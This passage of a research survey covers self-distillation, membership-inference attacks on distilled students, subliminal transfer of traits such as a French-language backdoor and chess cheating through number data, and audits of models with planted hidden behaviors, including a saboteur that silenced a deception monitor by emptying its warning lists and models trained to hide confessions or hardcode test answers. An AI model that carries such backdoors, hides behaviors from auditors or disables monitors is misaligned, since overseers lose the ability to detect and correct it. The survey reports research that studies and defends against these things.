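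*What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pressure against hesitation explains why some students get worse. Privileged teachers lowered the probability of words such as "wait", "but" and "check", both in training that improved the student and in training that made it worse. When the researchers removed or reduced the loss at those words, the student's use of them changed by about 1% at most, and accuracy did not improve. The pressure against hesitation therefore does not by itself explain why some students get worse.

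### Limiting the teacher's influence

Yang and colleagues' own method, RLSD, uses a reward to determine whether to reinforce an attempt, and the teacher only to determine how strongly to adjust each token. A token's weight is the teacher's probability divided by the student's if the attempt is correct, and the inverse of that ratio if it is wrong. The method keeps the weight between 0.8 and 1.2, and mixes it with the ordinary update so that the teacher's influence falls to zero over the first 50 steps.

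Suppose a correct attempt contains a token to which the teacher assigns a probability of 60% and the student 40%. The ratio is 1.5, which the limit cuts to 1.2. Training starts with an equal mix of this ratio and the ordinary weight of 1, so the token receives 1.1 times the ordinary reinforcement. The teacher cannot turn reinforcement into punishment or introduce a token that the student did not write. RLSD averaged 56.2% on the five tests.

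RLSD tightly limits the hidden answer's influence but does not remove it. The answer still affects the weight of each token, and changing the relative weights changes the direction of the combined update. Yang and colleagues therefore claim more than their argument supports when they describe RLSD as free of leakage.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DemoPSD*, kept the teacher's probabilities as a target but blended them with the student's, giving the teacher less weight where the two disagree more. The target is

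$$p_{\text{target}}(w) \propto p_T(w \mid c)^{1-\alpha}\; p_S(w)^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ rises with the disagreement, up to a maximum that the developer chooses. If the teacher gives two tokens 90% and 10%, the student gives each 50%, and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the target is 75% and 25%. On questions from four sciences, the method beat both SDPO and reinforcement learning, by up to 4.2% when the researchers sampled 16 answers per question.

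A large disagreement can also mean that the student is wrong and has something to learn. When the teacher is a larger model, Yu and colleagues separate these cases by giving both models the same hint and measuring the remaining difference between their predictions, which should mostly reflect ability. Leaving out the 20% of tokens with the largest remaining difference roughly halved the benefit of training at step 100, while leaving out a random 20% hardly mattered. This test does not carry over directly to self-distillation, because teacher and student start as the same network and would make identical predictions at that point if given the same prompt.

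### How much does the hidden reference add?

If the teacher and student start as the same network, it seems that any improvement must come from the solution in the teacher's prompt. Zhang and colleagues checked this by removing the solution. They built AMPLE-MATH, a set of 5,319 mathematics problems, each with six references that give the same answer but differ in how much reasoning they include. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, for 100 steps with different references and tested it on 384 other problems, of which the untrained model solved about 80%.

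| What the teacher received | Average length in tokens | Gain in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reference | 0 | 1.80 | 0.20 to 3.47 |
| The answer to another problem | 13 | 1.67 | 0.07 to 3.32 |
| The correct answer | 13 | 2.41 | 0.86 to 3.99 |
| A polished solution | 526 | 3.10 | 1.54 to 4.73 |
| A complete record of the reasoning | 4,916 | 2.38 | 0.91 to 3.86 |

The student gained more than half as much with no reference as with the best one. The polished solution's advantage of 1.30 points is statistically significant on its own, but not after correcting for the comparison of six kinds of reference. On three outside competitions with 30 problems each, students had gained an average of 4.1 points by step 50 with no reference, 4.9 with the polished solution and 2.3 with the complete reasoning.

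The teacher without a reference still differed from the student in how it used Qwen3, which can answer directly or reason at length first. As in the original method, the student wrote its training attempts in direct mode and the teacher scored them in reasoning mode. If both had used the same mode, they would have given identical probabilities, and the loss would have started at zero. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training made the model's existing reasoning ability easier to use, because both modes share the same weights. The gains were largest on problems that the untrained model never solved in four direct attempts but solved 62% of the time when it reasoned first.

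The content of the reference still matters. The student did about two points worse when the teacher received a full-length solution to a different problem than when it received the right one. Zhang and colleagues made that comparison for two kinds of reference, with one training run each.

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* that a complete solution is not especially valuable to show the teacher. They compared it with the name of a strategy, a general framing of the problem, the problem's category, and the answer alone. The scores are averages over three mathematics competitions.

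| Model | Untrained | Full solution | Strategy | Framing | Category | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.9 | 43.9 | 40.8 | 42.8 | 43.6 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.3 | 63.4 | 64.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.1 | 66.7 | 68.2 | 66.9 | 67.2 | 66.8 |

The category averaged 18 tokens and the full solution 657, yet the category gave slightly better results on the two larger models. The full solution changed the teacher's predictions most at every model size, so a large effect on the teacher does not guarantee a better student. Tian and colleagues took each competition's best score from eight checkpoints, which inflates the trained models' results. Their teacher and student also used different modes, so some of the improvement over the untrained models may not come from the privileged text.

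Zhang and colleagues' results for a second model, SmolLM3-3B, complicate Yang and colleagues' account of why performance declines during self-distillation. At step 50, the student whose teacher received the complete reasoning was 2 points ahead of the one trained without a reference. By step 100, both had fallen below the untrained model, the one trained without a reference by more. Because the decline also occurred without a reference, a solution hidden from the student cannot be its only cause.

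When the same two students at step 50 answered directly, the complete reasoning lowered the score by 10.6 points instead of raising it by 2. If an auditor had tested only one mode, their conclusion about which student was better would have depended on which mode they chose.

The way the student writes during training matters too. When Zhang and colleagues let it reason at length in its training attempts, the references that had been associated with better performance were now associated with worse performance, in both models. The training loss then also covered only the opening of each attempt, so it is unclear which difference was responsible. A record that listed the teacher's model and the reference solutions, but not the two modes or the length of the attempts, would not have been enough to predict whether training would help.

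### Detecting which records the student trained on

Even when a reference adds little to accuracy, the student can retain information about the record that contained it. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) studied membership inference, working out whether a particular record was in the training data. Their example is a hospital that trains a student on case descriptions while the teacher receives confidential clinical notes. Someone who already has a patient's case and notes might use the released student to tell whether the hospital trained on them.

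A simple test is to measure how probable the student finds the reference answer. This barely works for distilled students, because they train on text they wrote themselves and never directly on the reference. Lu and colleagues' attack, called Leaky, examines newly sampled text instead:

1. Train eight comparison models in the same way as the student, on similar data that excludes the record in question.
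2. Give the student the question and its reference answer, and sample eight responses.
3. Remove the reference answer from the prompt. For each token in the responses, compute its probability under the student and under each comparison model.
4. Compute the gap $d = \log p_{\text{student}} - \max_k \log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability under comparison model $k$.
5. Average the gaps over all tokens, keeping positive gaps in full and multiplying negative ones by a small number.

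Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 60% and the highest comparison model gives it 30%. The gap is $\log 2$, or 0.69, which suggests that this record taught the student something the other data did not. If the student gives the next token 50% and the highest comparison model 55%, the gap is −0.10 and hardly counts. Positive gaps are rare (only 7% of tokens for one student trained on mathematics), so an ordinary average over all the tokens hides them.

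Lu and colleagues tested five student models in mathematics, medicine and programming, using 512 training records and 512 other records for each of the 15 pairs of model and subject. They measured the attack's success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen training record scores higher than a randomly chosen other record. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

| Attack | Mean AUROC |
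|---|---|
| Leaky | 0.875 |
| Best earlier method for each student | 0.614 |
| Best earlier method, applied to Leaky's sampled responses | 0.826 |

Most of the improvement therefore came from looking at new responses instead of the reference answer. The attack worked best on Qwen3-1.7B in medicine, where it correctly identified about 379 of the 512 training records at a threshold that wrongly flagged about 5 of the 512 other records.

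These figures suggest that individual records leave traces in the weights, but they do not show that the student contains the hidden answers. The attack detects whether a record was in the training data, and the student trained on the question and on corrections based on the answer. In one mathematics test, leaving the reference answer out of the sampling prompt lowered AUROC only from 0.916 to 0.880, so most of the signal was available from the question alone.

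In the main tests, the teacher for Qwen3-1.7B was also a separate, larger model, Qwen3-8B, with the reference in its prompt. When Lu and colleagues used a frozen copy of the student as the teacher instead, the attack was less successful at every checkpoint they compared, but it still became more successful as training went on.

Developers can reduce the traces, with some tradeoffs. Lu and colleagues tried LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, and a version that also limits each record's effect on the update and adds random noise. The noisy version restricts how much any one question can change the weights, including through the solution-specific part of its update.

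| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | AUROC, mathematics | Gain in accuracy, mathematics | AUROC, medicine | Gain in accuracy, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.92 | 5.0 points | 0.97 | 4.0 points |
| LoRA | 0.65 | 2.5 points | 0.79 | 2.5 points |
| LoRA with limits and noise | 0.49 | 1.7 points | 0.50 | 0.04 points |

Besides the student's token probabilities, the main attack requires the model the student started from, the teacher, the training configuration and similar data, which the attacker uses to build comparison models trained the same way. Some of these requirements can be relaxed. An attack that used only the student's text output, but still had the comparison models, averaged an AUROC of 0.75. When the comparison models for mathematics were trained on a different public dataset, AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.88. Using one comparison model instead of eight lowered AUROC by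 an average of 0.15.

An inspector who has only the policy cannot build matched comparison models. They also have to guess which records to test, because the attack checks records they already have and cannot list the contents of an unknown dataset. A developer who kept the training data could search it for a record directly.

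## Traits that pass through unrelated training data

Searching the training data works when an inspector knows which record or word to look for, as OpenAI did when it filtered out creature words. But a teacher can pass on a trait through data with no visible connection to it, such as lists of numbers.

### A digit the student never saw

A teacher's probabilities carry more information than its answers. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) give the example of a network that recognizes a picture of a BMW but still gives a small probability to "garbage truck" and a much smaller one to "carrot". A teacher may also give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. A student that matches these probabilities learns which 2s look like 3s and which look like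 7s.

Hinton and colleagues trained a large network on 60,000 handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller "student" network made 146 errors when it trained on the correct labels alone, and 74 when it also matched the large network's probabilities. The team then removed every 3 from the images used to train a student, and that student still recognized 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test. Most of its errors came from generally scoring "3" too low, and adding a constant to that score raised the number of threes it recognized to 996, or 98.6%. They chose the constant on the test images, which makes the corrected figure slightly optimistic. A student that trained only on 7s and 8s got 47.3% of all test digits wrong, or 13.2% after a similar correction.

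The student's training images included no 3s, but it learned to recognize a 3 from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits. An inspector who only listed the digits in the training images would have wrongly concluded that the student could not recognize a 3.

### Learning a preference from numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported a stranger effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Nature* published a later version in 2026. Their main experiment has five steps:

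1. Give a language model a system prompt (an instruction placed before every conversation) that tells it to love owls. This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers.
3. Throw away any answer that contains something other than numbers in the requested format.
4. Train a student on the remaining answers. The student starts from the same base model and never receives the teacher's system prompt.
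5. Ask the student for its favorite animal, in 50 different phrasings.

A student model trained on numbers its teacher wrote, without the teacher's probabilities, often names the teacher's favorite animal as its own. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment on another Qwen model, using 100,000 number sequences per teacher. When asked what animal it loved, the model named a cat in 8% of answers before training and 42% after training on a cat-loving teacher's numbers.

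The preference did not transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen, or when Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each answer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains both results by treating the teacher as something like a random network, which turns a preference into arbitrary-looking patterns. Only a student with the same internal structure can recover the preference from those patterns, and a small change to the data destroys them.

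A favorite animal is a harmless trait and easy to ask about. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tests more complicated traits, and several of the original researchers worked on it.

| Teacher's trait | What the student trained on | Student's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters accurately | 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions | 59.8% correct | 27.3% before training |
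| Answers in French if the prompt contains a female name | About 90,000 number sequences | French for 23.5% of prompts with female names | 0.0% for prompts with male names or none |
| Cheats in a chess game it cannot win fairly | 100,000 number sequences | Cheated in 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training; at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the trait |

The second trait is a backdoor, a behavior that appears only after a trigger. An auditor who tested this student without using a female name would never have seen it answer in French. The chess result is closer to a safety problem, since the student tampered with the game after training only on numbers.

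The team also repeated the letter-counting test across base models. A Nemotron student trained on the Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control student. Direct training on the task raised Nemotron's accuracy to 80.9%, so the model was able to learn it.

Access to the teacher's probabilities made a large difference in some of these experiments. In one, the teacher had learned to predict the outputs of a small random network, a task no student could have seen before. When a student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities on unrelated words, its predictions explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. When a student was trained only on the teacher's chosen words, its predictions explained none of the variation. The backdoor transferred through sampled numbers alone, but with a differently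 built teacher and 4.5 million sequences, and the student answered in French at most 17.0% of the time. Each sampled number carries noisy information about the teacher's probabilities, so the student needs many more examples to learn the same thing.

### The theorem about shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why the base model matters. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights $\theta_0$, and training moves the teacher a short distance to $\theta_0 + \Delta$. If the student then takes one small training step to match the teacher's outputs on any inputs, its weights move either toward the teacher's or at right angles to that direction, never away from them.

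Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, gives a formula that makes the reason visible. Let $J(x)$ be a table of how much each output on input $x$ changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J(x)\Delta$. If the student reduces the squared difference with a step of size $\eta$, its weights move by

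$$\delta \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^\top J(x)\big]\,\Delta$$

To compare the two movements, multiply them together:

$$\Delta \cdot \delta \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\|J(x)\Delta\|^2\big] \ge 0$$

The result is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative, whether the inputs are numbers, code or random noise. It is zero only if training did not change the teacher's outputs on those inputs. If the teacher was trained with a single small gradient step toward naming owls, the student's step also makes the student more likely to name owls, or at least no less likely.

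A model with two weights, both starting at 0, shows the effect. Its score for "owl" is $w_1$, and its score for a certain number is $w_1 + w_2$. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises $w_1$ to 1, which also raises the number's score to 1. The student trains only to match the teacher's score for the number. Gradient descent raises both of its weights equally, from 0 to 0.5, so its owl score also rises to 0.5 although it never trained on owls.

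Now suppose a student from another base model uses its weights differently, so its owl score is $w_1 - w_2$. It learns the number equally well, again with weights of 0.5, but its owl score stays at 0.

The theorem covers one small step near the starting point, while real training takes thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) studied later steps in a small network designed by Cloud and colleagues. The network has ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to recognize digits, and nobody trains its extra outputs. These "ghost" outputs still change because they share earlier layers with the digit outputs (*Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, 2026). The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and trains on images of random noise to match only the teacher's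 three extra outputs.

Over 100 runs, the student recognized 55.3% of real digits on average, where guessing would give about 10%. About 78% of its training steps pointed slightly in the direction that improves digit recognition, although the average alignment was tiny (a cosine of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction). When Kitkana and Arora removed the helpful part of each step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, but the student still matched the extra outputs just as well, so a developer could not have told the two students apart by their training loss.

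Training the teacher further can help or hurt transfer. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains that a larger change in the teacher at first gives the student a clearer signal, but that the student can recover a smaller fraction of that change as the teacher moves far from their shared starting point.

### An artifact of fine-tuning, or a hidden steering vector?

The theorem does not predict how strong the effect will be in a language model, and two explanations published in 2026 seem at first to conflict. Nief and colleagues attribute the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. These weights form two thin matrices whose product is the change to each weight matrix, $\Delta W = BA$. The rank of this change is the number of independent directions it can use. For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, a rank-1 change has 8,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16 million under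 full fine-tuning.

Nief and colleagues trained students on 10,000 number sequences each, using different LoRA ranks. The effect was strongest at a middle rank, 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and vanished under full fine-tuning. They also varied the system prompt and switched the added weights on and off at different words. Most of the cat preference came from the added weights at the word "Qwen" in the default system prompt, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud." They concluded that the effect is fragile and depends on LoRA's settings and the context used in training.

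Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, asked what the student learns. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity while it runs, to push its behavior in some direction. They calculated one vector for the teacher's system prompt and another for the student's training:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{base}}(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h_{\text{base}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

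$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{student}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) - h_{\text{base}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal activity at a particular layer, $x$ is a request for numbers, and $s$ is the system prompt. The teacher's and student's vectors pointed in similar directions and became more similar during training. Adding the student's vector to the base model produced much of the preference without any training. Undoing the change along that vector in the student removed more than half of the preference. Students acquired almost none of the preference when they trained on numbers that the teacher wrote with its own vector removed.

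This account also predicts which animals transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the teacher's vector to the base model did not make it name the animal, and students of those teachers did not learn the preference.

The two accounts are largely compatible, because one concerns the training conditions and the other concerns what the student learns under them. A steering vector is a simple change that a low-rank update can easily produce. Nief and colleagues' results fit this, since the strongest single direction in the added weights accounted for most of the effect at ranks below 64. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of preferences under full fine-tuning.

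But a later test contradicted the claim that the effect depends on LoRA. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, noticed that Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need larger ones. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the peak at middle ranks disappeared and the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student 3%. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning and every rank they tested transferred the preference strongly.

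Repeating a small dataset did not have the same effect. High-rank students that went through 10,000 sequences 40 times acquired less of the preference than students that went through 25,800 sequences twice. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can memorize a few examples, but that with many different ones, learning the preference that produced them is simpler. Plain gradient descent also transferred the preference, given enough different examples and a much larger learning rate. This weakens Blank and colleagues' claim that transfer requires an adaptive optimizer, which adjusts the step size for each weight. In these experiments, Feng and colleagues reported the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so the percentages show what can happen rather than what a typical developer should expect.

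The steering-vector account also has limits. One vector may be enough for a preference for cats, but it did not reproduce everything the student had learned about counting letters. Dubiński and colleagues trained a vector directly on the letter-counting task, and it reached 48.8% accuracy, below the best student's 59.8%. On words with more occurrences of a letter than the teacher had trained on, the student got 11.1% right and the vector got none right.

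Hidden traits are difficult to block. One approach is to penalize the student for moving far from the base model, but Feng and colleagues found that penalties on weight changes made transfer stronger. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a penalty on changes in output probabilities, which starts strong and fades during training, substantially reduced transfer in models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. When Kitkana and Arora applied this method to their digit network, accuracy fell only from 55.3% to 49.0%. A developer therefore can't assume a penalty will help without testing it in the same kind of training.

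### Related traits and other kinds of output

An auditor who knows the teacher's trait may still test the student for the wrong trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) trained students on the outputs of teachers that preferred particular cities, animals or colors, with 30 options in each category. They measured how much each option's probability rose, across five language models and several kinds of training data.

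In 678 of 900 cases, the student's probability of some other option, usually a related one, rose by a larger factor than its probability of the option the teacher preferred. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of "green" more than its probability of "emerald". The pattern persisted when Zhao and Zhong compared final probabilities instead of increases. An auditor who asked only about emerald might conclude that little had transferred.

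A trait passed on through number sequences can also appear in images. Amjith and colleagues trained students on number sequences from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which processes both text and images. Afterward, 53 of 56 students represented unrelated pictures as slightly more like pictures of the teacher's favorite thing. The team then put students into an image generator that uses the same language model to read its prompts. With a student whose teacher preferred cats, the prompt "My favorite cute creature" produced cats 8.9 percentage points more often. When the teacher preferred a color, the students' internal representations shifted, but the colors in the generated images hardly changed.

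In text, the student sometimes inherited the subject without the teacher's attitude to it. When the teacher's system prompt told it to hate cats, students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% when the teacher loved cats. The teacher's attitude did matter for the color crimson, which students named as a favorite in 3% of answers when the teacher hated it and 65% when the teacher loved it.

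### Four ways to look for the trait

An inspector can look for a hidden trait in the training data or in the student. The first two rows of this table come from *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026). The last two come from Amjith and colleagues, who used different traits and a different model.

| Method | Materials | Success |
|---|---|---|
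| Show a language model samples of the data and let it propose system prompts that might explain them | Training data, and the base model to score each proposal | Named the animal in 0 of 20 runs |
| Search for such a prompt with text optimization | Training data and the base model's weights | Named the animal in 18 of 20 runs |
| Compare the probabilities of the student's answers with a reference model's | Student, reference model and 30 possible answers | Ranked the trait first for 5 of 30 students against the base model, and 17 against students with similar traits |
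| Compare the student's weights with the base model's | Both sets of weights and a list of 12,688 English words | Ranked the trait first for 24 of 30 students, and in the top ten for all |

Reading the training data can reveal a teacher's preference when the teacher writes ordinary text. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher that prefers, say, the United Kingdom answers everyday questions, and filters remove any answer that refers to its preference. Feng and colleagues report that human readers and language models can often still find subtle traces of the preference in the remaining answers. Lists of numbers contain no similar traces for a reader to find. The traces in text may also explain why phantom transfer can work between different base models.

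Whether questioning a student reveals the trait also depends heavily on how the auditor asks. Nief and colleagues used a system prompt that named ChatGPT while training some students on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves. Asked for a favorite animal, one student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the same prompt, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. Asking for a one-word answer can also miss the trait. Feng and colleagues report that many students answer "Qwen" when asked to name their favorite animal in one word, but still mention the teacher's animal in stories and everyday advice.

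Text optimization uses the data to recover the teacher's instruction. If a system prompt $s^*$ produced the data, then the average loss of the base model under any other prompt $s$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathcal{L}(s^*) + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)\big]$$

The second term is never negative, so no prompt predicts the data better on average than the one that produced it. Hu and colleagues search for that prompt with a three-stage method called SALVE. They first train a "soft prompt", a list of numbers that replaces the words in the system prompt, to predict the data. They then ask the model to repeat its system prompt in ordinary words. Finally, they build the answer one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that best predict the data. For one cat dataset, the recovered prompt described an assistant "with a profound love for cats".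 Several other optimization methods also found prompts that predicted the data better than the default, but these were gibberish.

SALVE could recover the animal from the training data even when the student had not acquired the preference, as with two Llama students that barely changed after standard training. Those students did acquire the preference when Hu and colleagues trained only the table that turns words into numbers for the network. A positive result is therefore a warning about the data and does not prove that a particular policy has the trait. An inspector also needs to know how the developer used the data, because Feng and colleagues used the same cat sequences to train one student that named cats 3% of the time and another that did so 87% of the time.

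The method was less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a steering vector instead of a prompt. In roughly a third of those runs, the search tested a description that named the animal but selected one that did not. SALVE did better on a more realistic dataset of human preferences, from which researchers had selected examples that would make a model sycophantic or malicious. For almost every student model, at least one of three runs produced a prompt from which another language model identified the trait, while random selections from the same dataset almost always led to harmless prompts.

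The weight comparison needs no training data. Amjith and colleagues' "weight lens" first finds a direction for each word in the base model's internal activity, using phrases such as "This is a cat". It then measures how strongly the student's weight changes can push the activity in that direction:

$$\text{score}(w) = \sum_m \big\| \hat\tau_w^\top\, \Delta W_m \big\|^2$$

where $\hat\tau_w$ is the direction for word $w$ and $\Delta W_m$ is the change in weight matrix $m$. The inspector ranks the words by this score. For the cat students the top word was "kitten", and for one student of a teal-loving teacher it was "turquoise", so even the misses were close. The lens also ranked the trait first for 14 of the 15 students with color preferences, which had not been visible in generated images.

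Every student has a highest-scoring word, even one without a hidden trait, so the team compared each student's scores with those of ten students trained on a neutral teacher's numbers. When they searched all the English words, this comparison perfectly separated the students with a hidden trait from those without one. An outside inspector would have to train similar neutral students and would need the exact model the developer started from, which is also required for the calculation that recovers a reward from two models.

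The 30 students in the main test covered only six traits, all animals or colors that a single word can name. A word list is a poor way to look for a rule such as "answer in French after a female name". Madl tested a behavior of this kind, agreeing with users' false beliefs, after removing words that express agreement or correction from the training loss. Students still acquired about 63% of the teacher's tendency, and four audits failed to detect it in two families of models. In a small digit network, Madl could predict transfer before training by checking whether the student's first step would point toward the teacher. The same check gave only a weak signal for the sycophantic language models, so Madl recommends controlling which teachers and data enter training instead of relying on a check of the finished model.

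## What audits of finished models find, and what training records add

Madl's four failed audits tested for only one behavior. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing on a much larger scale. They trained hidden behaviors into copies of Llama 3.3 70B and measured how often an automated investigator could identify those behaviors.

The team chose 14 behaviors, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. It trained four versions of each, for a total of 56 models, by combining two methods of training the behavior in with two methods of stopping the model from disclosing it.

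In the conversation method, a version of Claude, instructed to display the behavior, wrote 3,000 conversations. Llama was then trained to reproduce Claude's side of them, along with 3,000 ordinary conversations. Claude was a teacher with privileged information, like the teacher told to love owls, except that the training data openly showed the behavior. In the document method, Llama was trained on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the model had shown the behavior.

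Many of the models confessed when asked, so the team attacked them with prompts designed to extract confessions and had another language model rewrite the revealing answers. The team then trained half of the models on the rewritten answers alone, and gave the other half the original confessions as well, as examples of what to avoid.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned each target until the investigator had written 25,000 tokens, then submitted ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any of them was right. The team ran the investigator 16 times on every target with each of 13 sets of tools, which made 896 runs per set.

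| Tools added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many text openings, which the target continues outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up many conversations, and the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes the first words of many answers, which the target completes | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
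| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| A steering vector meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The helper was decisive because the investigator used the techniques badly without it. The investigator never tried text continuation in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

### Success depended on the training method

Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The groups had the same 14 behaviors and base model, and differed only in how the team trained them.

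| How the behavior was trained in | Training against confessions | Effect of tools that use internals, compared with chat | Success with the best overall tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Rewritten answers | 6.7 points better | 86.6% |
| Documents | Rewritten answers and confessions to avoid | 3.5 points worse | 82.6% |
| Conversations | Rewritten answers | About the same | About 31%, averaged over both conversation groups |
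| Conversations | Rewritten answers and confessions to avoid | 3.8 points worse | (included above) |

The 31% follows from the overall figure of 58.0%, since the four groups are equal in size.

An auditor who receives only the policy doesn't know which row applies, and so can't tell how strong the evidence from a failed search is. Suppose that half of all models have a hidden behavior, and that the auditor uses the best tool and never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds 86.6% of hidden behaviors, a model that passes still has a 12% chance of having one. If it finds 31%, the chance is 41%, but the audit report would look the same.

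For the hardest group, knowing the training method would mainly have given the auditor a reason to put little trust in a clean result. It would not have given the auditor a better tool, since nine of the twelve tools did worse on that group than ordinary chat, and none did more than 2.1 points better.

The best tools may succeed partly because they recover traces of the training data from the policy. Text continuation works best on models trained on documents without a chat format. For the model that favors Anthropic researchers, ordinary chat rarely revealed the behavior, and no tool that used the model's internals helped. But when a tool made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then tested how the model treated staff from different companies, and found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16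 on another. A developer's training files would have contained the same clue.

### Why internals helped on some models

One of the tools was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often label. It helped the investigator detect a document-trained model's skepticism of AI regulation. Using ordinary chat, the investigator found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs. The autoencoder showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about policy, and the success rate rose to 8 of 16. Two of the tools with a helper model reached 15 of 16 without access to the network's internals.

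Training on documents about a behavior probably makes such features easier to find, because the model learns facts about the behavior in words. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier evidence that simple analysis of internal activity can reveal what some document-trained models were trained on. They did not isolate why the same tools failed on models that had learned from conversations.

Finding a clue was also easier than interpreting it. One model writes programs that pass specific tests by hardcoding the answers. The autoencoder found features for the input format of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and never tested for hardcoding. Steering models toward honesty hurt the investigation, because they often admitted to faults they didn't have and the investigator pursued those false leads.

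These percentages are a poor guide to what the best current audit would find, since Haiku 4.5 is far weaker than the models an auditor could use today. The planted behaviors may also be unrealistically easy to find, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a network, while a fault that emerges over a long training run could be more spread out. Every target had a planted behavior, so the main results don't include a false-alarm rate for clean models.

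Human auditors have done better in at least one case. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier exercise by Marks and colleagues in which three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting its reward. The three successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. This suggests that wider access helps, but one team's failure is weak evidence, and the exercise did not distinguish how much the data helped from how much the weights did.

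### A blind search for saboteurs

Anthropic tested its own audit in a similar way. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at the company, for example by deleting files or breaking code. They instructed a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic, then trained the saboteurs on its responses, with the instruction and private reasoning removed. They also trained one of the three on documents that gave Claude a motive. The test also included two harmless models.

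Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions, using the settings of a real pre-release audit. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in those audits, then had two hours to review the results and decide which models were saboteurs. He could read individual conversations, some of which included the models' private reasoning.

Bowman classified all five models correctly, which coin flips would do about one time in 32. He gave each saboteur a more than 97% chance of trying to harm Anthropic, and each harmless model less than 50%. One saboteur was asked to fix a crashing program that monitors AI outputs for signs of deception. It stopped the crashes by making the program's lists of warning signs return nothing.

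The automated part of the audit identified only one of the three saboteurs. Petri flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but their average scores were no higher than those of the harmless models, and its summary reports did not mention the sabotage. Averaging hides rare events. If 10 of 2,000 conversations score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 1, the average is 1.045. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

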